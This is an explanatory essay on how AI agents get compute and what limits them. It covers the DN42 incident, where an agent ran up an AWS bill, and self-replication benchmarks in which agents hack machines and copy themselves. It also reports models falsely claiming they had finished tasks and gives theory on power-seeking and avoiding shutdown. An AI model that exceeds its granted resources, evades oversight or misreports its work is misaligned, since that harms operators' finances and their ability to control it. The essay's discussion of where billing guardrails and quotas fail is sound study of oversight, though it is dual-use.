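Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 8 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so the job would use 0.5 of each, and the score is −3. Another has 8 processors and 64 gigabytes free, so the job would use 0.5 of the free processors and 0.125 of the free memory, and the score is about −4.9. Borg places the job on the first machine. This keeps that machine's free processors and memory in balance for later jobs and leaves the second machine's spare memory for a job that needs it.

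The rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide compute, or the equivalent of about 7,000 machines in a fleet of a million identical ones. It had been in use for more than a year when the company announced it in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

AlphaEvolve wrote a formula for choosing where jobs run in Google's data centres. Google's engineers tested it in a simulator and installed it, and ordinary software, rather than AlphaEvolve, now applies it to each job. The formula ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, and it gives no team a larger budget. Google preferred readable code to a neural network that would place each job itself, partly because engineers can inspect and debug the code. Since the same formula is used for every placement, engineers who inspect it carefully once can give well-informed approval even though nobody checks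 the placements one by one.

By May 2026 the agent had become a core part of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The agent also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Such gains free up machines but also give engineers more proposals to inspect.

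### When a manager approves nearly everything

Research runs are harder to approve in bulk because each one tests a different idea. Suppose an agent at an AI company proposes 200 runs a week, and a careful manager with unlimited time would refuse 20 of them. A second agent reviews the proposals and rejects 40, leaving 160 for the manager. A proper check takes half an hour and the manager has five hours, so the manager checks ten runs at random, refuses any bad ones and approves the rest.

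A good reviewing agent might catch 16 of the 20 bad runs and let 4 through. The manager would find one of those about every four weeks and approve 99.8 per cent of what arrives. A poor agent might catch only 4 and let 16 through, and the manager would then find about one a week and approve 99.4 per cent. The approval rates are almost the same, although a company with the poor agent wastes four times as many runs. Over 13 weeks, the manager would refuse about 3 runs in the first case and 13 in the second, so random checks can reveal the difference if somebody counts the refusals.

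In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agents have real authority over most of these runs. The manager has formal authority over all 160 but learns the value of only 10, so E, the probability that the manager is informed, is 0.0625. With the poor reviewer, nine in ten of the runs that reach the manager are sound, so the agents' informed choice prevails with probability 0.9375 × 0.9, or about 84 per cent. In another 9 per cent of cases, a bad run goes ahead because neither the agents nor the manager knows it is bad.

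The manager still sets the size of the budget, say 1,000 chips, and the agents decide how to use it. The manager's control weakens if the agents later ask for 2,000 chips and the only evidence for the request is a summary the agents wrote.

AI review of AI work is already routine in software. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they take effect, and Claude also writes most of that code. Anthropic's analysis of past incidents on claude.ai found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. This is a useful extra check, but a reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may miss the same mistakes.

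Anthropic also reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago. This could be because Claude's work has improved or because staff are paying less attention. Anthropic's success rate for Claude doesn't fully separate these explanations, because a session counts as successful only if Claude clearly finished the task without needing corrections, and users who stop looking for mistakes also stop making corrections. OpenAI's high intervention rate on longer tasks is better evidence that people are still paying attention.

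### Can human approval become nominal?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of important institutions without any AI system seizing power. Organisations that delegate work to cheaper and faster AI systems gain an advantage, which pressures others to follow. The decisions then become too fast and too complex for people to check. People keep their titles and legal right to refuse, but they are only nominally in charge. Institutions have also served human interests partly because they needed human workers, and that reason weakens as AI replaces those workers.

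Waiting for human approval leaves chips idle, which creates pressure to automate decisions about compute. If a typical run takes four days and the chips then wait a day for a manager's approval, the company loses a fifth of its chip time. A competitor that approves runs instantly gets 25 per cent more runs from the same hardware. Anthropic expects a similar problem with code, where human review will limit the pace of development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

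A published critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI and leave out the mechanisms that would connect each step to the next. The objection is strong here because delegating a decision does not by itself mean losing control of it. Boards have always approved budgets without checking every purchase, and a manager who delegates a decision can take it back. OpenAI did so in the summer of 2026, when it stopped its agents' jobs and let staff decide which could resume. It was able to interrupt its most valuable research, at great cost, so its authority over that research is more than nominal.

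But OpenAI acted after its models had broken into another company's systems, which nobody could overlook. A slow decline in the share of runs that managers understand would cause no such alarm. Managers might also find it harder to intervene over time, because fewer of them would know how to choose experiments without the agents. So far the evidence supports the first part of the argument better than the last. Agents make more and more of the choices inside projects, but company leaders can still stop the projects and have recently done so.

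Kulveit and colleagues regard mandatory human oversight as a stopgap and propose measuring how far decisions have shifted to AI, for example by tracking the share of corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. A company could do the same for compute by recording how many runs its agents proposed, how many a person investigated, and how often those investigations changed the decision. It could also add a few deliberately bad proposals to the queue to check whether the manager rejects them or approves them as a formality.

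## How does a running AI system get more compute, and what limits it?

A running AI system can use more compute without anyone submitting a proposal, which a manager would see before approving a research run. It may write more tokens before it answers, or even rent servers and pay for them. Operators permit all of this, within limits that work in very different ways.

### Longer reasoning and more agents

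A customer who sends a question to a developer's model can set a maximum number of tokens for the response. The model determines how long it reasons within that limit. It may stop after 2,000 tokens on an easy question and use the full limit on a hard one, and the customer has authorised either outcome in advance. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, a limit of 100,000 tokens permits between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 5 to 30 seconds of work for one H100 at its peak rate. Real systems take longer because they generate text well below that rate.

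An agent can also hand parts of a task to subagents, each with its own instructions and often its own token limit. Limits on each agent then no longer control the total. Suppose every agent may use 100,000 tokens and start four others, and the operator allows two generations of subagents:

total agents = 1 + 4 + 16 = 21

Together the agents can use 2.1 million tokens on the task. A third generation would bring the total to 85 agents and 8.5 million tokens. The operator can remove the command that starts subagents, limit the number of generations, or give the whole group a single allowance, which caps their total use however they divide the work.

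### Autoscaling

More users need more copies of the software that serves them. Kubernetes, an open-source system that many companies use to run programs across a group of servers, adds these copies, called replicas, by a fixed rule:

replicas needed = ceiling(current replicas × measured load ÷ target load)

"Ceiling" means rounding up to a whole number. If four replicas are running at 90 per cent load and the target is 60 per cent, the formula gives 4 × 90 ÷ 60 = 6. But if the operator has set a maximum of 5, Kubernetes starts only one more replica. If the amount of work stays the same, each replica then runs at 72 per cent load. Kubernetes repeats the calculation every 15 seconds by default, and it keeps getting 6 but stays at 5 because of the maximum.

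Replicas also need servers to run on. When the existing servers are full, a new replica waits until the operator or another piece of scaling software adds one. That software has its own limit on the number of servers.

As with the retailer's servers, people set the rule and software carries it out, so anyone who knows the settings can work out the result beforehand. The AI system can still affect how much compute it gets. Suppose the four replicas start at 45 per cent load, for which the rule gives three, and the operator then switches to a model that writes answers twice as long. If the load doubles to 90 per cent, the rule gives six, although neither the model nor anyone at the company decided to double the number.

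An agent that chooses its own machines instead reads a task, estimates what it needs, and picks the type of server, how many to use, and how long to keep them. No engineer has written a rule that determines these choices, so nobody can calculate them in advance. The agent can handle jobs that no engineer planned for, but it can also misjudge a job by a factor of a thousand. The Kubernetes formula can't make an error that large because its maximum is 5.

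### The operator's credentials

An agent can choose machines only if it has access to a cloud account. Cloud providers accept commands from programs through an interface called an API, and each command includes a credential, such as a secret key, that identifies the account. If an agent uses its operator's key, the provider treats the agent's commands as the operator's own.

Many agents receive far more access than their task requires. Docker, which sells tools for isolating software, says Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherits all the permissions of the engineer who starts it instead of having its own, narrower ones. An engineer who can launch a hundred servers may therefore give an agent that power when asking it to fix a bug. Docker also says most coding assistants plan an action and carry it out in one cycle, before the engineer has read the plan.

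An operator can also let an agent ask for more compute but leave the decision to a person. DevToCash's *Build an AWS Service Quota Agent* (2026) explains how to build an agent that watches how close an AWS account is to its quotas. The agent forecasts when growing use will reach a quota and checks whether the operator's autoscaling maximums fit within it. It can then recommend cleaning up unused resources, adding an alarm, requesting a higher quota or asking a person. It submits alarms and quota increases as a proposed change to a configuration file, which people can review. The only command it can send that changes anything in AWS is a request for a higher quota, which requires approval and is subject to a hard cap.

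### Services that sell to agents

Until recently, a person had to open the cloud account and enter a card number before an agent could do any of this. *Agents can now create Cloudflare accounts, buy domains, and deploy* (Cloudflare, 2026) announced a system that removes most of those steps. Cloudflare, which hosts websites and runs customers' code on its servers, designed the system with the payments company Stripe, which offers it as Stripe Projects.

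The user logs in to Stripe and tells an agent what to build. The agent selects a service from a catalogue. Stripe then confirms the user's identity, and Cloudflare opens an account and returns a credential for the agent to use. Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token that stands in for the user's card, so the agent never sees the card number.

A person must still accept Cloudflare's terms of service. Someone who already has a Cloudflare account must grant access to it, and someone without a payment method on file must add one. Cloudflare says the process requires no other human steps. By default, an agent can spend at most $100 a month with each provider, so an agent that used ten providers could spend $1,000 a month. Users can raise the limit, and Cloudflare suggests that they then set budget alerts, which warn about spending but don't prevent it.

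These are a vendor's claims about a product in open beta. The announcement shows an agent putting one application online, but gives no figures for how many agents buy services this way or how much they spend. It also doesn't explain how the $100 limit works for services that charge by use, where the provider learns the cost only after the customer has used the machines.

Other companies are competing for the same customers, including io.net, a marketplace for renting GPUs, which has a service called Agent Compute. The payment protocol x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025, can remove the need for an account. A program asks a server for a service, and the server replies with a price and the web's standard code for "payment required", 402. The program then signs a payment, typically in a digital token pegged to the dollar, and repeats the request with the payment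 attached. No person needs to approve the individual purchase. Somebody decides beforehand to put money into the agent's wallet, and the agent can spend no more than the balance unless someone refills it.

### The DN42 case

In May 2026 an agent with an ordinary AWS key ran up a bill of $6,531.30 in about a day. It was trying to map DN42, a hobbyist network where volunteers practise using the public internet's routing technology. The main account is *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* by Lan Tian (2026), a participant in the network.

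On 9 May an account called JertLinc3522 opened a request on the site where DN42 keeps its registry. It said it was an AI agent whose user wanted it to join the network and index it. The agent asked an administrator to do the registration, because its instructions barred it from writing code in repositories. It said this had to be done by the following week, when the AWS key from its user would expire. The volunteers pointed it to the registration guide. When it replied that it could not write code without explicit permission, they told it to ask its owner.

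The owner said yes, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post based on Lan Tian's account and drafted with AI assistance. Later that day, the agent submitted a proposal to scan DN42's entire range of IPv6 addresses every hour, at a combined 100 gigabits per second. It had chosen five large AWS servers for the job. Each had 48 virtual processors and 22.5 gigabits per second of bandwidth, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). The agent also added load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, and Lambda functions, which are small programs that AWS runs on demand.

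No number of servers could have completed that scan. The range contains 2¹²⁰ addresses, or about 72 quadrillion blocks of 2⁶⁴ addresses each. A DN42 volunteer estimated that scanning one block at the proposed speed would take on the order of a thousand years. Community members thought a rented server at $5 a month would have been enough for a sensible version of the job.

The agent urged the volunteers to hurry, saying its servers were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". Instead, participants kept it busy with pointless calculations and an invented opt-out procedure. Lan Tian describes a silent consensus in the chat channel to waste the agent's tokens and AWS resources.

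After about 24 hours the operator shut the agent down, complaining about the cost and about charges on a card. According to Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, an email sent to the DN42 mailing list about an hour later reported the bill and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. The volunteers refused. AWS later reduced the bill by about 71 per cent, to $1,894.

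The five servers account for only a small part of the original amount. At AWS's usual price of a little over $2 an hour for that size, they would cost roughly $260 a day, about a twenty-fifth of the bill. The operator said the agent had repeatedly deployed the same CloudFormation template. CloudFormation is an AWS tool that creates everything listed in a file, and each deployment duplicated servers, load balancers and functions. This explanation is consistent with the size of the bill, but the operator's statement is the only evidence for it. The volunteers' efforts to waste resources may also have added to the total.

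Accounts differ on how far the agent acted alone. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* says the agent set up the servers autonomously. InfoQ also says the agent chose the servers, but stresses that the operator had given it full AWS access and a deadline. Kelly does not specify what set up which machines. The only specific permission in these accounts was for writing code in the registry. The agent may have persuaded its operator to allow that, but none of the accounts shows the operator approving five servers or the duplicates.

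The agent therefore requested the compute, and the operator authorised it by handing over a key that could launch almost anything. AWS allowed the launches and supplied the machines. The operator received the bill, though who is legally liable for an agent's purchases is a separate question. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the operator had formal authority and the agent had real authority, but unlike the subordinate in their model, this agent was not better informed than the operator.

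There is some doubt about the episode itself. One participant in Lan Tian's chat logs thought the first message didn't read like an agent's and suspected a scam. The later appeal for donations would also fit a scam. Kelly notes that the original request is behind a login and the email is missing from the public archive, so outsiders can't check either. The case is better evidence of what an unrestricted key allows than of how agents usually behave.

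### Limits that refuse the request

A low enough quota would have stopped the DN42 agent at once. AWS limits the total number of virtual processors a customer's ordinary servers can use in each region. Under a quota of 32, AWS would have refused even the first server, which needed 48. A quota also limits how fast a customer can spend money. The servers in this case cost about 4.5 cents per processor-hour, so 32 processors would cost at most $1.44 an hour, or $35 a day. But the quota applies to each region separately, so an agent that could use ten regions could spend ten times as much.

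Quotas can also rise. An agent that launches servers in a loop produces the kind of usage that prompts AWS's automatic quota management to request an increase. An operator who relies on a quota to contain an agent therefore has good reason to leave that feature off.

The other way to refuse a request is with a *scoped credential*, a key that permits only certain actions. The DN42 key had a time limit but, according to InfoQ, did not restrict what the agent could launch. The bill works out at about $272 an hour, so a full week would have cost around $46,000. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends account-wide policies that block expensive server types. InfoQ also advises giving each agent its own account, so that the operator can set strict limits without disrupting other work.

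Schmidt argues that restricting an agent to small servers limits the damage it can do. This works for each launch, but a thousand small servers can cost as much as a few dozen large ones, so the operator also needs to limit how many the agent can launch. After shutting the agent down, the DN42 operator promised to start a smaller one with a restricted key and scanning capped at 100 megabits per second. Kelly found no evidence that this happened.

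Quotas and scoped credentials are effective against a fast agent because AWS checks them before it launches anything. But Kelly points out that neither accounts for what a particular task has already spent. An agent can run for a month on a job that should have taken an hour and still stay within its quota.

### Why a budget alert comes too late

A budget is supposed to fill that gap. The operator sets an amount, and the cloud provider sends a warning when spending passes it. But the warning is delayed while the provider collects usage data and calculates the charges. AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and promises to refresh the underlying billing data at least once a day. For daily budgets, AWS waits until it has a full day's figures, so each alert reflects the previous day's spending.

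The cost of the delay is easy to estimate:

spending before the warning = spending per hour × hours of delay

The table applies this to the average rate of the DN42 bill, $272 an hour.

| Basis of the warning | Delay | Spending before the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Record of each server launch | 5 minutes | $23 |
| Budget updated every hour | 1 hour | $272 |
| Budget updated every 8 to 12 hours | 8 to 12 hours | $2,177 to $3,266 |
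| Billing data a day old | 24 hours | $6,531 |

Somebody then has to read the warning and act on it, which may take longer than the delay at night. For a person who forgets to switch off one server at $2 an hour, a day's delay costs $48. An agent that can launch another set of servers every few minutes could run up a ruinous bill in the same time. Kelly cautions that nobody knows whether the DN42 operator had set any alerts, so the case doesn't show an alert failing. The argument against relying on alerts is based on AWS's update schedule.

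Attackers with stolen keys have exploited the same weakness. InfoQ reports that attackers stole the access keys of a three-person agency, which normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month, and ran up $14,000 in one day using Claude models through AWS. At that rate, even a budget that updated every eight hours could have missed more than $4,600 in charges between updates.

AWS can also attach an action to a budget, such as a policy that blocks new servers once spending passes the threshold. This doesn't require a person to read an alert, but it depends on the same late data. A policy that only blocks new servers also leaves existing ones running, and the operator keeps paying for them.

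Some cloud providers offer faster warnings. Huawei Cloud's *How Often Is a Budget Updated?* (2024) describes hourly updates to budgets and alerts. Snowflake's *Cost management — Updating budgets more frequently* (2025) describes an hourly option too, but the customer pays for the extra compute it uses. AWS customers can monitor usage instead of billing data. AWS records a server launch within minutes, and an operator can set an alert on that record. AWS's DevOps Agent, which investigates faults in a customer's systems, costs $0.0083 per second of work, or about $717 for a full day. Gandha and Mishra, who work for AWS, explain how to set an alarm on the agent's daily usage. The operator can convert that usage into dollars without waiting for a bill.

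The strictest control is a hard cap, which stops the work when spending reaches a fixed amount. Companies can apply one to tokens fairly easily, because the software that passes requests to a model can count tokens and estimate their price in real time. But Kelly points out that such a cap covers only calls to the model. The DN42 agent's expensive commands went to AWS, so a token counter would not have counted them.

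A hard cap on a whole cloud account can shut down a company's website because an unrelated agent overspent. It can also be triggered by wrong figures. In July 2026, a pricing error caused AWS's cost software to send customers estimates of up to $2.5 trillion. One customer with $0.19 in real charges received an estimate of $2.5 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges*. Software that closed accounts based on those estimates would have shut down customers who owed a few cents. If each agent has a separate account, a false alarm on one account shuts down only that agent.

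Waxell checks each of an agent's commands before it reaches the cloud provider and holds expensive ones until a person approves them. Kelly concedes that this fails if the agent keeps its own cloud key, since it can then send commands directly to AWS. Waxell's budget feature also counts spending on models but not the cloud bill. An operator can avoid both problems by giving the agent no key that can launch servers and having a person approve each launch, but this brings back the delays that made automation attractive.

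Better billing data would not have been enough to prevent the overspending at Amazon. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs*, reported that the company spent $1.8 million on a Claude job that went 860 per cent over budget and failed. Those figures imply a budget of about $190,000. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, reported that the overspending went unnoticed for nearly five months. A one-day lag in billing data can't explain that delay. Amazon had a budget for the job, but the work continued after spending exceeded it.

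## Why might an AI system seek more compute than it was given?

The DN42 agent rented far more than it needed because it misjudged the job. A more capable agent might seek extra machines because they would help. Since 2007, researchers have argued that more computing power helps with almost any goal, so even a system with a harmless purpose would seek more of it unless its designers prevented this. "Seek" and "want" here describe the choices a system makes and imply nothing about feelings.

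### The argument from usefulness

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something counteracts them, including a drive to acquire resources. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) applied this to computing power with the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible. The robot needs processors to run its chess program and money to buy books and tutors, so it develops subgoals of getting more processors and money. It may break into other people's computers to do so, because its goal includes nothing except chess.

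The robot in this argument maximises expected utility. It scores every possible outcome, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) defended this assumption by arguing that other agents can exploit a system with inconsistent preferences. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in a circle. But in *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pointed out that an agent loses little by being inconsistent if it rarely meets anyone who would exploit it.

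Bostrom's case rests on two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system's only goal might be to calculate digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. More compute would let a superintelligent system run faster and for longer. Even if its final goal concerned only one small region of space, it could use computers elsewhere to work out how best to use that region.

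Bostrom also wrote that acquiring resources would not be worthwhile if an agent had no easy way to get them or turn them into something useful, or if competitors already held them.

The argument applies to compute only if three conditions hold. The system must choose actions by their effect on a goal, more compute must improve the result enough to outweigh what the system gives up to get it, and nothing else the system values may rule out the way it gets the compute. More compute improves results on many tasks, but the other conditions depend on how people built the system and what limits they set.

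### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this argument mathematically. They used a standard model called a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, actions that move an agent between them (sometimes with an element of chance), and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible.

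"Power" in this model is the ability to achieve many different goals. To find the power of a state *s*, one takes a range of possible reward functions, works out the best an agent could do from *s* under each, and averages the results:

power of *s* = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of (best total reward from *s* − reward at *s*)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The formula subtracts the reward at *s* because the agent is already there and can't change it, and the fraction in front converts a total into an average per step. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, an agent that can only stay in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can move to any of three states and stay there has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

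Turner and colleagues proved that actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal. Suppose the futures behind one action include a copy of all the futures behind another, once the states are relabelled. If the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour the action with more futures as favour the other. This is because whenever a shuffle favours the action with fewer futures, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that favours the action with more.

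That result requires a symmetry that few environments have. Another of their theorems covers many more environments, but only for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. It implies that avoiding being switched off is optimal under most reward functions, because an agent that is off can never reach another state. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is optimal under most reward functions, including many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

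Chips and money don't appear in the theorems, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal, even when they outperform people, and that in most real tasks an agent can't observe everything that matters. Some shuffles of the rewards are also more likely than others in practice, because designers try to specify good rewards. They left extending the theory to trained systems for later work.

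### Renting compute with four possible outcomes

Suppose an agent analysing a data set will get outcome A if it stays on the machine it was given, but can choose between outcomes B, C and D if it rents a second machine. We don't know what the agent values, so assume the value of each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so there is a three in four chance that the agent has to rent the second machine to get the best one.

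This assumes that renting is free. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and renting costs *c* on the same scale, the agent rents only when the best of B, C and D beats A by more than *c*:

probability of renting = 3/4 − c + c⁴/4

| Cost of renting | Probability that the agent rents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% |

A cost equal to a quarter of the gap between the worst and best possible values is enough to remove the bias towards renting.

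When renting has a cost, the probability of renting also depends on how the values are distributed. If they all lie between 0.45 and 0.55, the agent has little to gain from a better outcome, and a cost of 0.05 lowers the probability to 27 per cent. If they are spread between 0 and 1, the same cost leaves it at 70 per cent.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, contrasts agents that are easy to please with agents that are hard to please. In this example, an easily pleased agent might find three of the outcomes perfect and one worthless, with each outcome equally likely to be the worthless one. If renting has a small cost, this agent rents only when A is worthless, or one time in four. A hard-to-please agent might find one outcome perfect and the other three worthless, with each equally likely to be the perfect one. It rents unless A is perfect, or three times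 in four. Tarsney proves more generally that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

Training can change the result too. Suppose a developer has trained the agent to value finishing on its own machine (A) at 0.9, while the values of B, C and D are still random. Even if renting is free, the probability that at least one of them beats A is only 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent.

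### How much the argument predicts

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested Bostrom's claims by assuming that a superintelligent agent has randomly selected desires and asking which choices would be rational. Gallow found that the agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, and give it more choices later. But Gallow found no general bias towards acquiring resources, and concluded that the odds of an agent choosing to acquire them should be no better than even.

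Part of the disagreement is about whether something useful to have is also worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources first. An agent on a short task may have the same reason not to rent a server if setting it up takes longer than doing the work.

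The biases Gallow found can also conflict. A rented machine gives an agent more options but may leave more to chance, because the provider could run out of capacity or close the account. Replying to readers of a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow said it was hard to tell which bias would be stronger when an action offers more choices but is less predictable. Gallow also said the natural objection is to how the analysis assigns probabilities to desires. It treats the value of each possible world as independent of the others, whereas a real agent would probably value similar worlds similarly.

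That problem also affects the four-outcome example. If B, C and D are the same analysis saved under three file names, the agent should value them equally, and the probability that renting is better falls from three quarters to a half. If the agent could instead choose among a hundred file names on its original machine, counting each file name as a separate outcome would lower that probability to 3 in 103, though no operator would expect extra file names to stop an agent from renting servers.

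Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a similar objection to Turner's theorem. In the model, being switched off is a single state that the agent can't leave. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can't leave either. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then make agents harmless simply by adding a Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same, counting them is a poor guide to whether it would resist being switched off.

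Thorstad also argues that shuffled rewards reveal little about a trained agent. A person who would help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her, but listing more possible crimes doesn't make the person more likely to commit one. Similarly, a trained agent's values come from its training, and most of the shuffles may never have been likely. Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and replied that it may still be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

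Omohundro's informal argument avoids some of these problems because it doesn't rely on random goals. Omohundro starts with a particular goal, such as winning at chess, and asks whether more compute would help. Developers train agents to complete tasks, and many of those tasks go better with more compute, so the argument gives a reason to expect agents to request it. It gives less reason to expect them to take compute without permission. Thorstad points out that money would serve many of a person's goals, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An agent might likewise value a larger quota and still accept a refusal.

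Gallow also warns that the claim that power is useful can become true by definition. Tarsney replies that even a fairly simple result can help predict behaviour. If extra compute improves an agent's prospects whatever it wants, then any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it when doing so has no downside, and will accept a small enough risk to get it. Tarsney concedes that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, so the result rarely applies exactly. It is most informative about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it wanted. Where many powerful agents compete and seeking power is risky, the result may predict fairly little. An agent that rents servers under a quota is much closer to this situation.

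One agent's gain in power need not come at another's expense, as Tarsney notes, but when chips are scarce it often does.

### Finishing a task or growing

An agent may seek more compute to finish a task, or because it expects to use the compute for whatever it does next. It may keep seeking more even if its goal has a clear end. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and could keep checking forever if checking had no downside for it.

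A small cost for each check can give the agent a reason to stop. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that it has succeeded, and each check halves the remaining risk of failure. The first check is worth 0.5 per cent of the value of the task, the second 0.25, the third 0.125 and the fourth 0.0625. If each check costs 0.1 per cent of that value, the agent stops after three. But this works only if the agent itself counts the cost, so a cloud bill that only its owner cares about would not stop it.

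The two motives lead to different behaviour once the work is finished. An agent that rented ten servers for an analysis, and counts their cost, has reason to shut them down afterwards. An agent that wants to grow would keep them or use them to earn money to rent more. If an operator offered an algorithm that did the same work on five servers, both kinds of agent would adopt it, because efficiency helps with almost any goal, but the agent that wants to grow would find another use for the other five.

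A single episode can be misleading. The DN42 agent's duplicate servers could look like an attempt to grow, although its operator blamed repeated use of the same template. Better evidence of such an attempt would be an agent keeping machines across unrelated tasks, or doing its current task worse to get more machines. But an agent with unwanted goals may have reason to hide them, so it might avoid this behavior if it knows its operator is watching.

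An agent whose only goal is to finish its task can still do serious harm. If it has a deadline and too few machines, it has a reason to break into someone else's, even if it plans to stop using them the next day.

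## Have AI systems obtained compute that nobody gave them?

Researchers study separately whether an agent can break into someone else's machines and whether it will try. To measure ability, they tell a model to obtain machines or copy itself and record how far it gets. To measure inclination, they give it some other job and watch whether it takes more than the job needs. In at least two cases, agents also used compute without permission when nobody was testing for it.

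### What models can do when told to

Most tests of ability concern *self-replication*, in which an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. To replicate, the system must get compute to run the copy. In 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues studied whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems in *Evaluating LMAs Realistic Tasks*. They warned that once a system has all three abilities, it may become much harder to put bounds on what it can do.

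The most detailed test is the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, from 2025. It divides replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's parameters, getting money or compute, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running out of human control. It has 20 families of tasks, but the institute gives the number of individual tasks as 86 in one place and 65 in another. All the tasks ran in a closed environment, with simulated cloud providers and payment services where possible.

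The institute tested seven models. The best scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions of the tasks counted. Each model had ten attempts at a task and passed if any one of them succeeded. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

probability of passing = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A model that succeeds on one attempt in 15 therefore has about a 50 per cent chance of passing. A score at that level shows that a model can sometimes do the task, but the institute also found that the newest models reliably completed many of the core steps.

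Models did especially well at renting servers. They navigated cloud providers' websites, chose machines of a suitable size and handled cryptocurrency payments. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But every model failed the know-your-customer check, which required it to pass as a real person with identity documents. So in 2025, agents were much better at using a cloud account than at opening one under a false identity. The AI Security Institute expected models to get better at passing the check soon, because image generators were improving. An agent that uses its operator's account, as the DN42 agent did, doesn't have to pass the check.

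The scores could be too low or too high. Some models claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, and others refused to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation, so they may have been capable of more. But a model that passes each part separately may still fail to put the parts together. The institute therefore concludes only that a model that can't do every part probably can't replicate on its own.

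*RepliBench* includes simulated purchases, but Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) left buying compute out of their benchmark, *SOCK*, because access to money and suppliers is complex to simulate. They still consider it central to the more advanced forms of replication. They gave eight models five simpler tasks each, and the models passed 26 of the 40. In the hardest copying task, an agent had to copy its program to another container (a sealed-off environment) on the same network. By default, these containers had about one gigabyte of disk space. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 100 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, so passing is very weak evidence that an agent could find machines big enough to run a frontier model.

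### Results on newer models

The AI Security Institute later reported that the success rate on simplified replication tasks had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years.

In 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether agents could spread by hacking. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the agents broke into vulnerable machines, copied their own parameters onto them and launched working replicas that could continue the attack. AI Signal Daily's *Palisade, Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5, ByteDance* reports that the success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent within a year.

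Smaller improvements in each skill can produce such a jump, because one mistake can ruin a long task. Suppose an agent must get ten steps right to replicate. If it completes each step 75 per cent of the time, it succeeds at all ten about 6 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step, it succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. A model that seems safely unable to do the full task may therefore need only a few modest improvements to do it.

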